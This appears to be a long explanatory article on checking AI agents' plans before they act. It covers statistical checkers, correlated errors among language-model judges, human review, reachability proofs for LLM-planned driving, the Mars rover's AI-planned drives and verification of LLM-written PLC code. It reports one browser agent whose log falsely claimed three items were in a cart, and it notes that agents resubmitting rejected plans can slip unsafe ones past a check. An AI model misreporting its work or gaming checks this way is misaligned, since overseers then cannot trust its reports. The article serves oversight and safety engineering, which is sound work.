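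Simulation is good at finding common failures but poor at ruling out rare ones. A plan that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of getting through 500 simulated runs without a failure. That risk may be acceptable if the robot would only drop a cheap tube, but not if it could start a fire.

The calculation holds only if the runs are independent and nobody keeps trying until a plan passes. Repeating the same starting conditions 500 times in a simulator without randomness counts as only one test. A plan with a true failure rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and if an agent submits 20 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Agents that revise rejected plans automatically can easily create this problem. Testing the final plan on a fresh set of runs and counting every attempt help to avoid it.

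The bound also covers only the conditions the engineers sampled. Suppose 1% of real runs involve a sealed tube, the plan always fails in those runs, and the simulator never includes a sealed tube. The true failure rate could then be about 1.6%, even though the calculated bound is 0.6%. More runs of the same simulator would lower the calculated bound without reducing the extra 1%.

### How many unsafe plans get through?

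The error rates of any approximate check can be used to estimate how many unsafe plans it approves. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 plans, 2% of them unsafe, and a checker catches 90% of the unsafe plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. The last column replaces the 2% with 18.6%, the rate of dangerous plans measured for GPT-5.

| | 2% unsafe | 18.6% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 200 | 1,860 |
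| Unsafe plans caught | 180 | 1,674 |
| Unsafe plans approved | 20 | 186 |
| Safe plans rejected (false alarms) | 490 | 407 |
| All approved plans | 9,330 | 7,919 |
| Share of approved plans that are unsafe | 0.21% | 2.35% |

In the first case, the checker reduces the share of unsafe plans from 2% to 0.21%, but it also rejects 490 safe plans. Only 180 of the 670 rejected plans, or 27%, are unsafe. If a person spends ten minutes on each rejected plan, the work takes about 112 hours, nearly three-quarters of it spent on safe plans.

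In the second case, the same checker approves more than nine times as many unsafe plans. The 18.6% figure comes from tasks in a safety benchmark, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. But to judge how safe the approved plans are, an organisation needs to estimate how many unsafe plans its agent writes, as well as know how accurate the checker is.

Whether 20 unsafe plans are too many depends on what they do. Twenty unnecessary reminder emails would only annoy people, but deleting 20 customer databases could ruin a company. The 90% figure must also come from tests on similar plans. How well a judge finds wasted steps in household tasks is weak evidence of how many dangerous payments it would catch.

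### Do more checkers help?

A second checker that also catches 90% of unsafe plans would miss only two of the remaining 20 if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. It would probably miss more if both checkers are language models, because language models learn from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item on average.

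Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The panel is worth k votes if φ is 0 and one vote if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best member scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%.

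The same correlation, φ, can be applied to the 10,000 plans. If each of two checkers misses 10% of unsafe plans, the chance that both miss a given unsafe plan is 0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent runs a plan only if both checkers approve it and that the checkers' false alarms are as strongly correlated as their misses.

| Correlation between the checkers' errors | Unsafe plans approved | False alarms |
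|---|---|---|
| One checker only | 20 | 490 |
| 0 (independent) | 2 | about 955 |
| 0.391 | about 9 | about 773 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 | 490 |

At the correlation Kohli measured, the second checker still catches about half of the unsafe plans that the first one misses, but more than four times as many get past both checkers as would if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's judges classified sentences and didn't review plans. Some of their errors may also have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions.

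Models' errors also overlap in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, so a checker from a different developer should help somewhat. But errors also overlap more between more accurate models, so the overlap may not disappear as models improve.

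Looking for disagreement between models can miss errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error can be internally consistent, leaving no contradiction to find. If the planner and the checker both assume that a heater cools immediately, they will agree that opening the lid is safe.

A check that uses different information is more promising. A simulator can catch a collision that two readers overlooked, a symbolic checker can avoid a language model's mistakes with dates, and live data can reveal problems that the plan doesn't show. When He and colleagues tested Soteria on airline tasks, formally verifying the plans alone reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with a Gemini model. Splitting the plans into smaller parts and adding a runtime monitor, which checks actions during the run, brought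 both numbers to zero.

### How well do people review plans?

Many agents ask a person for approval before they act, and that person may know things about the situation that no model does. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this kind of review with 248 people. The participants saw an agent's plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, and others could only say whether they trusted them.

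Between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit the flawed plans trusted them, depending on the task and group. Some of this trust was reasonable, because an agent can succeed with an imperfect plan. In the credit card task, the automatic agent got the right result 78% of the time. The clearest failure came from a request for two currency transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it.

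Editing raised the currency plan's success rate only from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the average quality of the correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, because some people changed things that were already right. Asking a person to improve every plan can therefore introduce errors, especially if most of the plans are good.

People also find it hard to tell when they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures that had a confidence rating.

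This study is about finished code, but it supports the worry that people look less closely at plans that a checker has approved. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. People with more programming skill did better, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

A clearer display may not help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. One participant believed this, although the cart contained only two of them. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.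 People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With so few participants, the studies could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

Feedback looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of hidden mistakes they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of this. Seeing an obvious failure had a shorter effect. People caught half of the hidden mistakes that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. An organisation could mix a few plans with known faults into its reviewers' work and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. This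 would also measure the reviewers' error rate, which is needed for the calculation for 10,000 plans.

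## Can a vehicle's next moves be proved safe before it makes them?

A car is harder to check than the laboratory robot. The car's position and speed vary continuously, so no checker can list all its states, and the people around it make their own decisions. Testing alone would take too long. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 440 million km to show with 95% confidence that they drive better than people. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years, and the test would have to start again after every major software change.

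A proof is more practical if it covers only the situation the car is in now. Several times a second, a checker tries to prove that the next few seconds of the car's plan can't lead to a collision, whatever the surrounding traffic does within stated limits. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated this approach in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

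### Enclosing every possible position

Reachability analysis calculates a system's reachable set, which contains all the states it could be in at a given time, allowing for uncertainty. The check that Pek and colleagues describe works roughly like this:

1. Give every other road user a simple model of how it can move, with limits on its speed and acceleration.
2. Start from all the positions and speeds that fit the sensor readings, and work out everywhere that road user could be at each moment.
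3. Do the same for the car itself as it follows its planned path, allowing for errors in its steering and braking.
4. Compare the regions. If the car's region never overlaps another at the same moment, the plan can't lead to a collision in the model.

For example, suppose a sensor detects a vehicle 50 m ahead, travelling in the same direction at 10 m/s, with errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s. The model lets this vehicle accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², but not reverse. Its rear bumper could then be anywhere between these positions:

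| Time | Nearest position | Farthest position | Length of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | 49.5 m | 50.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 1 s | 55.0 m | 65.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 2 s | 55.1 m | 87.5 m | 32.4 m |
| 3 s | 55.1 m | 118.0 m | 62.9 m |

If the automated car holds 15 m/s, its front bumper will move 45 m in three seconds, which is still short of the nearest possible position. In four seconds it will move 60 m, so holding that speed for four seconds fails the check. The region of possible positions also grows quickly and would eventually block the whole road, so checkers cover only the next few seconds.

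On a real road, the region a vehicle could reach has two dimensions. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) start with a circle that moves at the vehicle's current velocity while its radius grows as ½at², where a is the greatest possible acceleration. If a is 10 m/s², the radius is 5 m after one second and 20 m after two. They then cut away the parts that the vehicle couldn't reach by following the lanes.

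The table gives positions at whole seconds, but a collision could happen in between. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to cover the gaps for systems with linear equations of motion. A program computes the set of reachable states at both ends of a short interval, joins the two sets with straight lines, and enlarges the result to allow for curved motion. This produces an outer approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. Programs usually use outer approximations because they can compute the exact set only in rare special cases. If the outer approximation stays clear of every obstacle, so does the real system, which makes the check sound. The check is also incomplete, because the approximation may touch an obstacle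 that the real system cannot reach.

### How much distance is enough?

When one car follows another in the same lane, the worst case is simple enough to work out by hand. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car reacts after a short delay and brakes too. To avoid a collision, the gap between them must be more than

d = v·t + v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

where v and w are the speeds of the rear and front car, t is the rear car's reaction time, and b and c are the two cars' braking rates. The first term is the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The second is its braking distance, and the third is the front car's.

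Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 s, and the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15 m before it brakes and 75 m while braking, and the front car stops after 56.25 m. The required gap is 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 m.

The result depends heavily on the braking rates. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 71.25 m. A checker still set to 6 m/s² would approve a gap less than half as long.

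The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough if the front car can brake at least as hard as the rear one, but otherwise the cars may touch while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the same reaction time, the formula gives a gap of 21.25 m. But the cars come closest three seconds after the rear car starts to brake, when both are moving at 6 m/s, and they need a starting gap of 23.5 m to avoid touching then. Pek and Althoff give a second formula for such cases in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

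Swerving can take much less room than braking, but the next lane has to be free. For the two cars at 30 m/s, Pek and Althoff's formula gives a distance of about 6 m, using the steering limits from their lower-speed tests.

### Always having a way out

A check that covers only the next three seconds could approve a manoeuvre that makes a collision unavoidable in the fourth. Pek and Althoff prevent this by requiring a fail-safe trajectory to follow every new manoeuvre. A trajectory is a path together with the time at which the car reaches each point. A fail-safe trajectory brings the car to a safe state, and the checker must verify it before the car starts the manoeuvre.

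The car's ordinary planner proposes a comfortable motion based on what other drivers will most likely do. The checker then finds the latest point in that motion at which the car could still escape, whatever other drivers legally do, and attaches a fail-safe trajectory there. The car rarely has to use this trajectory, because the planner soon proposes a new motion and the checker attaches a new fail-safe trajectory to it.

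Pek and Althoff show by induction that the car always has a safe plan. It starts parked, which is safe. While the car follows a verified plan that ends in an escape, the planner proposes a new motion. If the checker can verify the new motion together with an escape, the car switches to it. If not, the car keeps to the old plan, which is still safe because it allowed for everything other road users might do. Either way, the car has a verified plan when the next proposal arrives. Pek and colleagues store the current escape in a backup memory, so that the car can still carry it out if the checker's computer fails.

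The state at the end of the escape has to remain safe indefinitely. A vehicle can meet this requirement by standing still in a suitable place or by following another vehicle at a safe distance. But Orzechowski and colleagues point out that a full stop is not a safe state for a car that is crossing or joining another lane of traffic. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a system with several layers of fallback. The last is an emergency stop that doesn't have to pass the verifier, so the car always has a command to carry out, but that command isn't guaranteed to be safe.

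Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one demonstration, they replaced the planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The car stayed safe in every experiment, although the obstacles they describe were foam dummies or existed only in the car's software.

The researchers also recorded a person driving a 17 km route near Munich and applied the checker afterwards to see how often it would intervene in real traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, it verified 98.36% of 6,157 situations. About 47 of the other 101 were real dangers, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead or the sensor data were very uncertain. The other 54 or so were false alarms, mostly because the model didn't include right-of-way rules.

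That is a lot of false alarms for a drive of about 23 minutes, but they often came in clusters. A single vehicle that drove off the edge of the map caused about seven of them. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Each check took about 36 milliseconds on average, fast enough to repeat many times a second.

### A language model chooses the manoeuvre

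The induction argument holds for any planner, even a language model. In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) test this idea with a system called SanDRA. A program first describes the road, the car's speed and the nearby traffic in English. From this description, the language model ranks its three best manoeuvres, each combining a speed action with a lane action. SanDRA then translates each manoeuvre into LTLf, a temporal logic for finite sequences. In the formulas below, a is the car's acceleration in m/s².

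| Action | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | G(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) | The speed hardly changes. |
| Accelerate | G(a > 0.2) | The car speeds up throughout. |
| Decelerate | G(a < −0.2) | The car slows down throughout. |
| Stop | F(G standstill) | The car comes to a stop and stays there. |
| Follow lane | G(in current lane) | The car stays in its lane. |
| Change lane | F(G in left lane), or the same for the right | The car moves into the next lane and stays there. |

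For each manoeuvre in order, SanDRA computes an outer approximation of the states the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other road users. If this set becomes empty at any time, the car has no safe way to carry out the manoeuvre, so SanDRA rejects it and tries the next. If it rejects all three, the car carries out a fail-safe plan. Engineers can add traffic rules to the formula, such as G(vehicle ahead → gap > d), where d is the safe distance.

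In one example, a car approaches a junction at 7.7 m/s and the passenger has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice is to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This fails the safety check because the set of safe states shrinks until none are left after 2.4 seconds, when the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covers them all. The second choice, changing lanes at a steady speed, also fails, but the third, slowing down in the current lane, passes.

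But this choice also fails when Lin and colleagues add three German traffic rules. The car is already going too fast and is too close to the vehicle ahead to restore the safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids except in an emergency. The car therefore carries out its fail-safe plan and stops.

Lin and colleagues first tested the language model's choices without letting it drive. They took 800 recorded urban scenes, removed one car from each, and asked GPT-4o what that car should do. At least one of its three suggestions passed the check in 99.8% of scenes on average. After the team trained versions of GPT-4o and the smaller model Qwen3 on recorded motorway driving, the first suggestion alone passed more than 99% of the time, which was more often than before the training.

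These checks used the paths the other vehicles had actually taken, so they covered only one future per scene. They also left out the traffic rules, because many of the recorded drivers had broken them.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to respond, during which a car travelling at 15 m/s would cover 83 m. A small version of Qwen3, running on a local computer, took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible manoeuvres was faster than waiting for the language model, so SanDRA doesn't need the model to find a manoeuvre that passes. It uses the model to choose one that suits the situation and the passenger's wishes.

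In a second set of tests, SanDRA drove a simulated car on a motorway. Lin and colleagues compared four versions of SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on language models. Two versions assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity, while the other two used reachable sets to allow for everything those vehicles could do. Each system drove 30 times in each of three settings.

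| System | No collision: 4 lanes, lighter traffic | No collision: 4 lanes, denser traffic | No collision: 5 lanes, denser traffic | Time spent in fail-safe braking | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | – | 95–117 m |
| SanDRA, constant velocity | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 7% | 94–114 m |
| SanDRA, constant velocity and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25–26% | 68–84 m |
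| SanDRA, reachable sets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4–8% | 86–114 m |
| SanDRA, reachable sets and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26–27% | 70–86 m |

The first version of SanDRA crashed more often than DiLu in lighter traffic, which shows that a check does little good if its predictions are wrong. Both versions with reachable sets avoided every collision, and without the traffic rules the car still drove nearly as far in lighter traffic. Adding the rules made the car brake much more, partly because it started many runs too close to the vehicle ahead. Even then, the strictest version broke at least one rule in about a third of its time steps.

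Each run lasted only six seconds, so the 90 runs per system add up to nine minutes of driving. GPT-4o usually took 5.56 seconds to decide, so in a real car the run would have been nearly over before the model's first decision. Even 90 runs without a collision couldn't rule out a failure rate of 3%, so any stronger guarantee has to come from the proof.

### When is a non-empty set enough?

SanDRA checks whether the car has any safe way to carry out a manoeuvre. The overlap check at the start of this section instead takes one trajectory and encloses everywhere the car might go while following it. All of those positions have to be free, so making the set too large can only cause false alarms. In SanDRA, making the set of the car's own states too large could lead to an unsafe manoeuvre being approved, because the only safe states left may be ones the car can't actually reach.

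The exact set lies inside the outer approximation, so if the approximation is empty, the manoeuvre is impossible. The exact set can still be empty when the approximation isn't. SanDRA treats the car as a point that can accelerate forwards, backwards or sideways within fixed limits. That point could slide sideways into a short gap between two lorries, but a real car has to roll forward as it steers and might hit one of them. The outer approximation would include positions in the gap even if no real car could reach them safely.

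Lin and colleagues count a manoeuvre as verified if its set never becomes empty, but this doesn't prove that a safe path exists. A motion planner still has to find a trajectory that stays inside the set and that the car can follow. The checker can then enclose that trajectory, with its possible errors, and confirm that it stays clear of everything else. In the junction example, a planner found a trajectory for the third manoeuvre. An inner approximation, which contains only states the car can definitely reach, could also prove that a safe path exists if it wasn't empty.

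The fail-safe plan is there for when the planner finds nothing, and for the time after the period that SanDRA checks. In the motorway tests with reachable sets, this period was 1.6 seconds, but a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs five seconds to stop. Without a verified fail-safe plan, the car could finish an approved manoeuvre unable to avoid a crash.

The motorway tests didn't include all these safeguards. The simulator carried out each approved manoeuvre directly and used hard braking instead of a verified fail-safe trajectory. In one of the versions that assumed constant velocity, the car crashed once in 30 runs in denser traffic, despite checking the traffic rules and braking often. By the time it braked, it may have had no safe option left.

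### Hidden cars, sensor errors and drivers who break the law

The proof holds only if other road users behave in ways the model allows. Pek and colleagues assume at first that other vehicles obey certain rules, such as not reversing or entering a lane that runs in the opposite direction. If a vehicle breaks one of these rules, the checker drops that assumption for that vehicle and enlarges the region it could occupy. This helps if there is still time to react, but not if a car suddenly swerves across the centre line a few metres away.

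*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this limited guarantee "legal safety". A car is legally safe if it never causes an accident while everyone else behaves lawfully. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) similarly claim that the operator can fully control whether the car obeys traffic rules, unless someone else breaks them first. Such guarantees matter for liability, but passengers also want protection from other people's mistakes.

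The assumed limits on speed and acceleration are just as important. In their tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians never exceed 2 m/s, a fast walk. A child who ran into the road would soon leave the region the checker predicted. They also assumed that other vehicles never brake harder than 5 m/s², although Orzechowski and colleagues consider 8 m/s² realistic on dry asphalt. Lin and colleagues allow for 12 m/s². Higher limits make the guarantee stronger but enlarge the predicted regions, so the car has to drive more cautiously.

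Measurement errors are easy to include if engineers know how large they can be, since the checker can start from a larger set of positions and speeds. Objects that the sensors miss completely are much harder to allow for, because the checker has no data showing that it should draw a region around them. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

Orzechowski and colleagues account for road users who are out of view by placing an imaginary vehicle just beyond the point where the car's view of a relevant lane ends. The checker computes this vehicle's reachable set as if it were real, allowing for every speed from zero to 10% above the speed limit.

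In a simulated test, a container at a junction hid traffic coming from one side. Without the imaginary vehicle, the car kept its speed until a real one came into view, and then couldn't brake in time. With the imaginary vehicle, the car slowed to about 2.4 m/s, the speed at which it could still stop if something appeared. It could then give way to a real vehicle or carry on if the road was clear.

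This method still assumes perfect sensors and an accurate map. It ignores hidden vehicles that don't have right of way, so it wouldn't protect the car from a driver who runs a red light. The method can also be too cautious, because the checker has no memory. If a passing car briefly blocks the view of a lane that was empty a moment ago, the checker assumes a speeding vehicle could already be there.

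*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off more generally. It compares formal methods with simulated and road tests, and rates formal methods highest for covering every situation but lowest for the realism of their models.

### Why could a Mars rover do without a proof?

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that an AI model had planned. It drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2026). JPL operates the rover, and its engineers checked the plans by simulation and human review.

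Anthropic's language model Claude planned the Mars rover's routes using images taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints, the fixed points that the rover drives between. It wrote the commands in a language made for Mars rovers.

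JPL then ran the commands through a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rover. The simulation checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the rover's software, and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards on the way. Engineers also reviewed the routes and made small changes. At one point, the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level images, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route into finer steps.

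The number of variables measures how much detail the twin tracks, not how many kinds of ground it covers, so a large number doesn't make the simulation a proof. To prove that the rover couldn't get stuck, a checker would have to allow for every kind of ground that fits the images, including sand of every plausible softness. A checker that cautious would probably reject most useful routes. The two successful drives are also weak evidence of reliability, because a method that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time.

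Still, simulation and review suited this task much better than they would suit a car in traffic. The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of less than 3 cm per second. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers the same distance in about eight seconds. There were rocks and sand but no traffic, so the engineers could study the whole route before sending it, and the detailed simulation didn't have to predict anyone else's decisions.

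The rover's AutoNav system also steers around obstacles between waypoints, so the route didn't have to avoid every rock. AutoNav uses only what is visible from the rover and can't plan far ahead. The orbital images show more of the terrain, but in less detail.

Human review was worthwhile because nobody can pull out a rover that gets stuck in sand. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The engineers Anthropic quotes expect Claude to halve route-planning time, which should leave them more time to look for such hazards.

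## What can be verified before an agent changes an industrial process?

An industrial plant is in some ways easier to check than a car in traffic, because its owners control almost everything inside it. Small computers operate much of the equipment, and a checker can examine every possible run of some of their programs. But temperatures, pressures and liquid levels vary continuously, and engineers' equations describe them only approximately.

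### The layers of a plant

Most plants have several layers of control, and an agent's authority should shrink from one layer to the next.

| Layer | What it does | What an agent may change |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Operators set targets, start and stop equipment, and respond to alarms. | Targets and equipment, within fixed limits |
| Ordinary control | Controllers adjust valves and heaters to keep the process at its targets. | Draft programs, which engineers test and install |
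| Interlocks | Simple rules block dangerous commands, such as opening the inlet of a full tank. | Draft programs, with stricter tests |
| Safety system | Separate sensors, logic and valves shut the process down. | Nothing |

Ordinary control often runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment. Interlocks may run on the same computers or belong to the safety system.

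*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated acetone plant that limits what an agent can do. The agent can change the targets of eight controllers within fixed ranges, set the feed rate, start a standby pump, or request operations such as emergency cooling. It can't retune the controllers, change the limits at which the safety system acts, or override the safety system's commands. The safety system can override any command before it reaches the equipment.

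It also has its own measurements, so a faulty sensor in the ordinary controls can't affect it. But it still depends on working equipment. If a vent valve has jammed, a command to open it all the way won't release any more gas.

### Why do PLC programs suit model checking?

A PLC repeats a short cycle called a scan. It reads its inputs, runs its program once and updates its outputs, often many times a second. Most of the signals are yes or no, and the memory is finite. Here is a small interlock in Structured Text, a common language for PLCs:

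```
IF level_high THEN
  tripped := TRUE;
ELSIF reset THEN
  tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;
inlet_open := request AND NOT tripped;
```

The rule is that the inlet valve must be closed at the end of any scan in which the level is high, or G(level_high → ¬inlet_open). The program has three inputs and stores one value, "tripped", from the previous scan, so each scan has 2⁴ = 16 possible starting points. In the eight where the level is high, the program sets "tripped" and the last line closes the valve. The rule doesn't apply to the other eight. These 16 cases cover every combination of inputs and stored value, so the rule holds however long the PLC runs.

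If the last line came first, the valve command would use the old value of "tripped", and the valve would stay open for one scan after the level became high. A model checker would find this immediately. A tank can tolerate a delay of a few hundredths of a second, but a fast machine might not.

Language models make mistakes of this kind. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote a program to shift four stored bits by one place and add a new bit at the front. The program overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new value spread to all four places. Adding a 0 to 1111 gave 0000 instead of 0111. The program compiled, and a reset two scans later made the final outputs correct, which hid the mistake.

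Chen and colleagues tested eight models and four ways of generating code on 301 tasks. About 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% produced the right outputs in every scan tested. Of the 157 programs with wrong outputs that they examined, checking only the last scan would have missed 98, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

A test covers only the inputs that someone chose, even if it checks every scan. Model checking covers all possible inputs, but it has two main obstacles, according to *PLCverif* (2022): the formal model is hard to write, and real programs often run into state explosion. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, built the PLCverif tool to reduce both problems. It automatically translates a PLC program into a formal model and uses abstraction to keep the number of states down.

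PLCverif can pass the model to several checkers. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which proposes a successor, explains that the default is bounded model checking, which searches a limited number of scans, while another checker can prove a rule for any number. That limit matters for slow processes. If a pump must stop within 60 seconds of an alarm and each scan takes 10 milliseconds, the deadline comes after 6,000 scans, so a search of 1,000 scans can't reveal that a program misses it.

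CERN has applied PLCverif since 2019 to programs that protect people around one of its accelerators, and the tool is also used at the GSI heavy-ion accelerator in Germany. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) reports that the work at CERN corrected bugs in the PLC program before the system went into service. The work also improved the specification, since a failed check can mean that the rule is wrong rather than the program. Manual review had missed some of the violations, according to *ESBMC-PLC+*.

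Programs that use timers are still hard to verify. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran PLCverif on a large set of programs written by language models. PLCverif reached a verdict on about three-quarters of the properties of programs without timers or decimal numbers. For the 32 programs with timers, it reached no verdict on any of 174 properties, mostly because it didn't support them or couldn't translate the program. This is a limit of one set of tools, not of model checking itself, but it matters because many industrial programs use timers.

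### How full will the tank be?

The proof about the inlet valve covers only the program. To check a plan for filling a tank, a checker also needs to know how fast the water level can rise.

Suppose a 1,000-litre tank holds 600 litres and fills at 50 litres a minute, give or take 5. A checker can work out the lowest and highest possible volumes from the slowest and fastest flow rates. This is a simple case of the reachable sets used for cars.

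| Filling time | Slowest flow | Nominal flow | Fastest flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 915 litres | 950 litres | 985 litres | proved safe |
| 8 minutes | 960 litres | 1,000 litres | 1,040 litres | not proved |

At the nominal flow, the eight-minute plan fills the tank exactly to capacity. A simulation that used only this flow would pass the plan, although any faster flow would make the tank overflow. "Not proved" means that the tank might overflow, not that it will. The checker can approve a filling time of at most 400/55 minutes, or about 7 minutes and 16 seconds.

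The result depends on every number in the model. If the starting volume could be off by 20 litres either way, the seven-minute plan could end with 1,005 litres, so it is no longer safe. A better plan might fill the tank until a sensor reads 940 litres. If the sensor can be wrong by 10 litres and the valve takes up to 30 seconds to close, the tank holds at most 940 + 10 + 27.5 = 977.5 litres. This proof works for any lower starting volume, but it assumes that the sensor and the valve both work. A separate high-level switch in the safety system protects against overfilling if either fails.

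Intervals become less useful when quantities depend on each other. Suppose a pump moves water between two tanks that together hold exactly 1,000 litres. If the first tank holds 400 to 500 litres, the second holds 500 to 600. A checker that treats the tanks as independent would calculate a total of 900 to 1,100 litres and might raise a false alarm about a limit of 1,050. More advanced methods track these dependencies but require more computation. The simulated acetone plant has 113 connected variables, and Vyas and Mercangöz test actions on it by simulation rather than proof.

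### Agents that write PLC programs

Several systems have a language model write PLC code, then check the code before anyone installs it. LLM4PLC (2024) uses a syntax checker and a model checker, and a user guides the revisions. Agents4PLC divides the work among several agents and runs PLCverif between revisions. AutoPLC gives the model examples from a particular manufacturer and returns compiler errors to it.

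SemaPLC, built by researchers at Midea and the robot maker KUKA, also runs the program and forces its inputs to chosen values. Before that, the agent works through a checklist written by engineers. Among other things, it looks for commands that must never be active together, dangerous valve positions during an alarm, and control that continues after a sensor has failed.

Tu and colleagues compared these systems on 117 tasks with 607 formal properties, using PLCverif as the judge.

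| System | Average pass rate, seven models | Pass rate, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| SemaPLC without its tools | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

A program passed if it satisfied at least 80% of its properties. The average task has about five, so a program could often break one and still pass. This threshold is reasonable for comparing systems but far too lenient as a safety rule. However, properties without a verdict counted as failures, so some rejected programs may have been correct. SemaPLC's developers ran the comparison themselves, and the system's lead with GPT-5.5 was only 2.6 percentage points.

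The benchmark's properties had to be corrected before they could be used to check programs. PLC engineers found defects in 43 of the 117 tasks, including wrong constants and contradictory rules. Without the engineers' review, PLCverif would have rejected some correct programs and passed some faulty ones.

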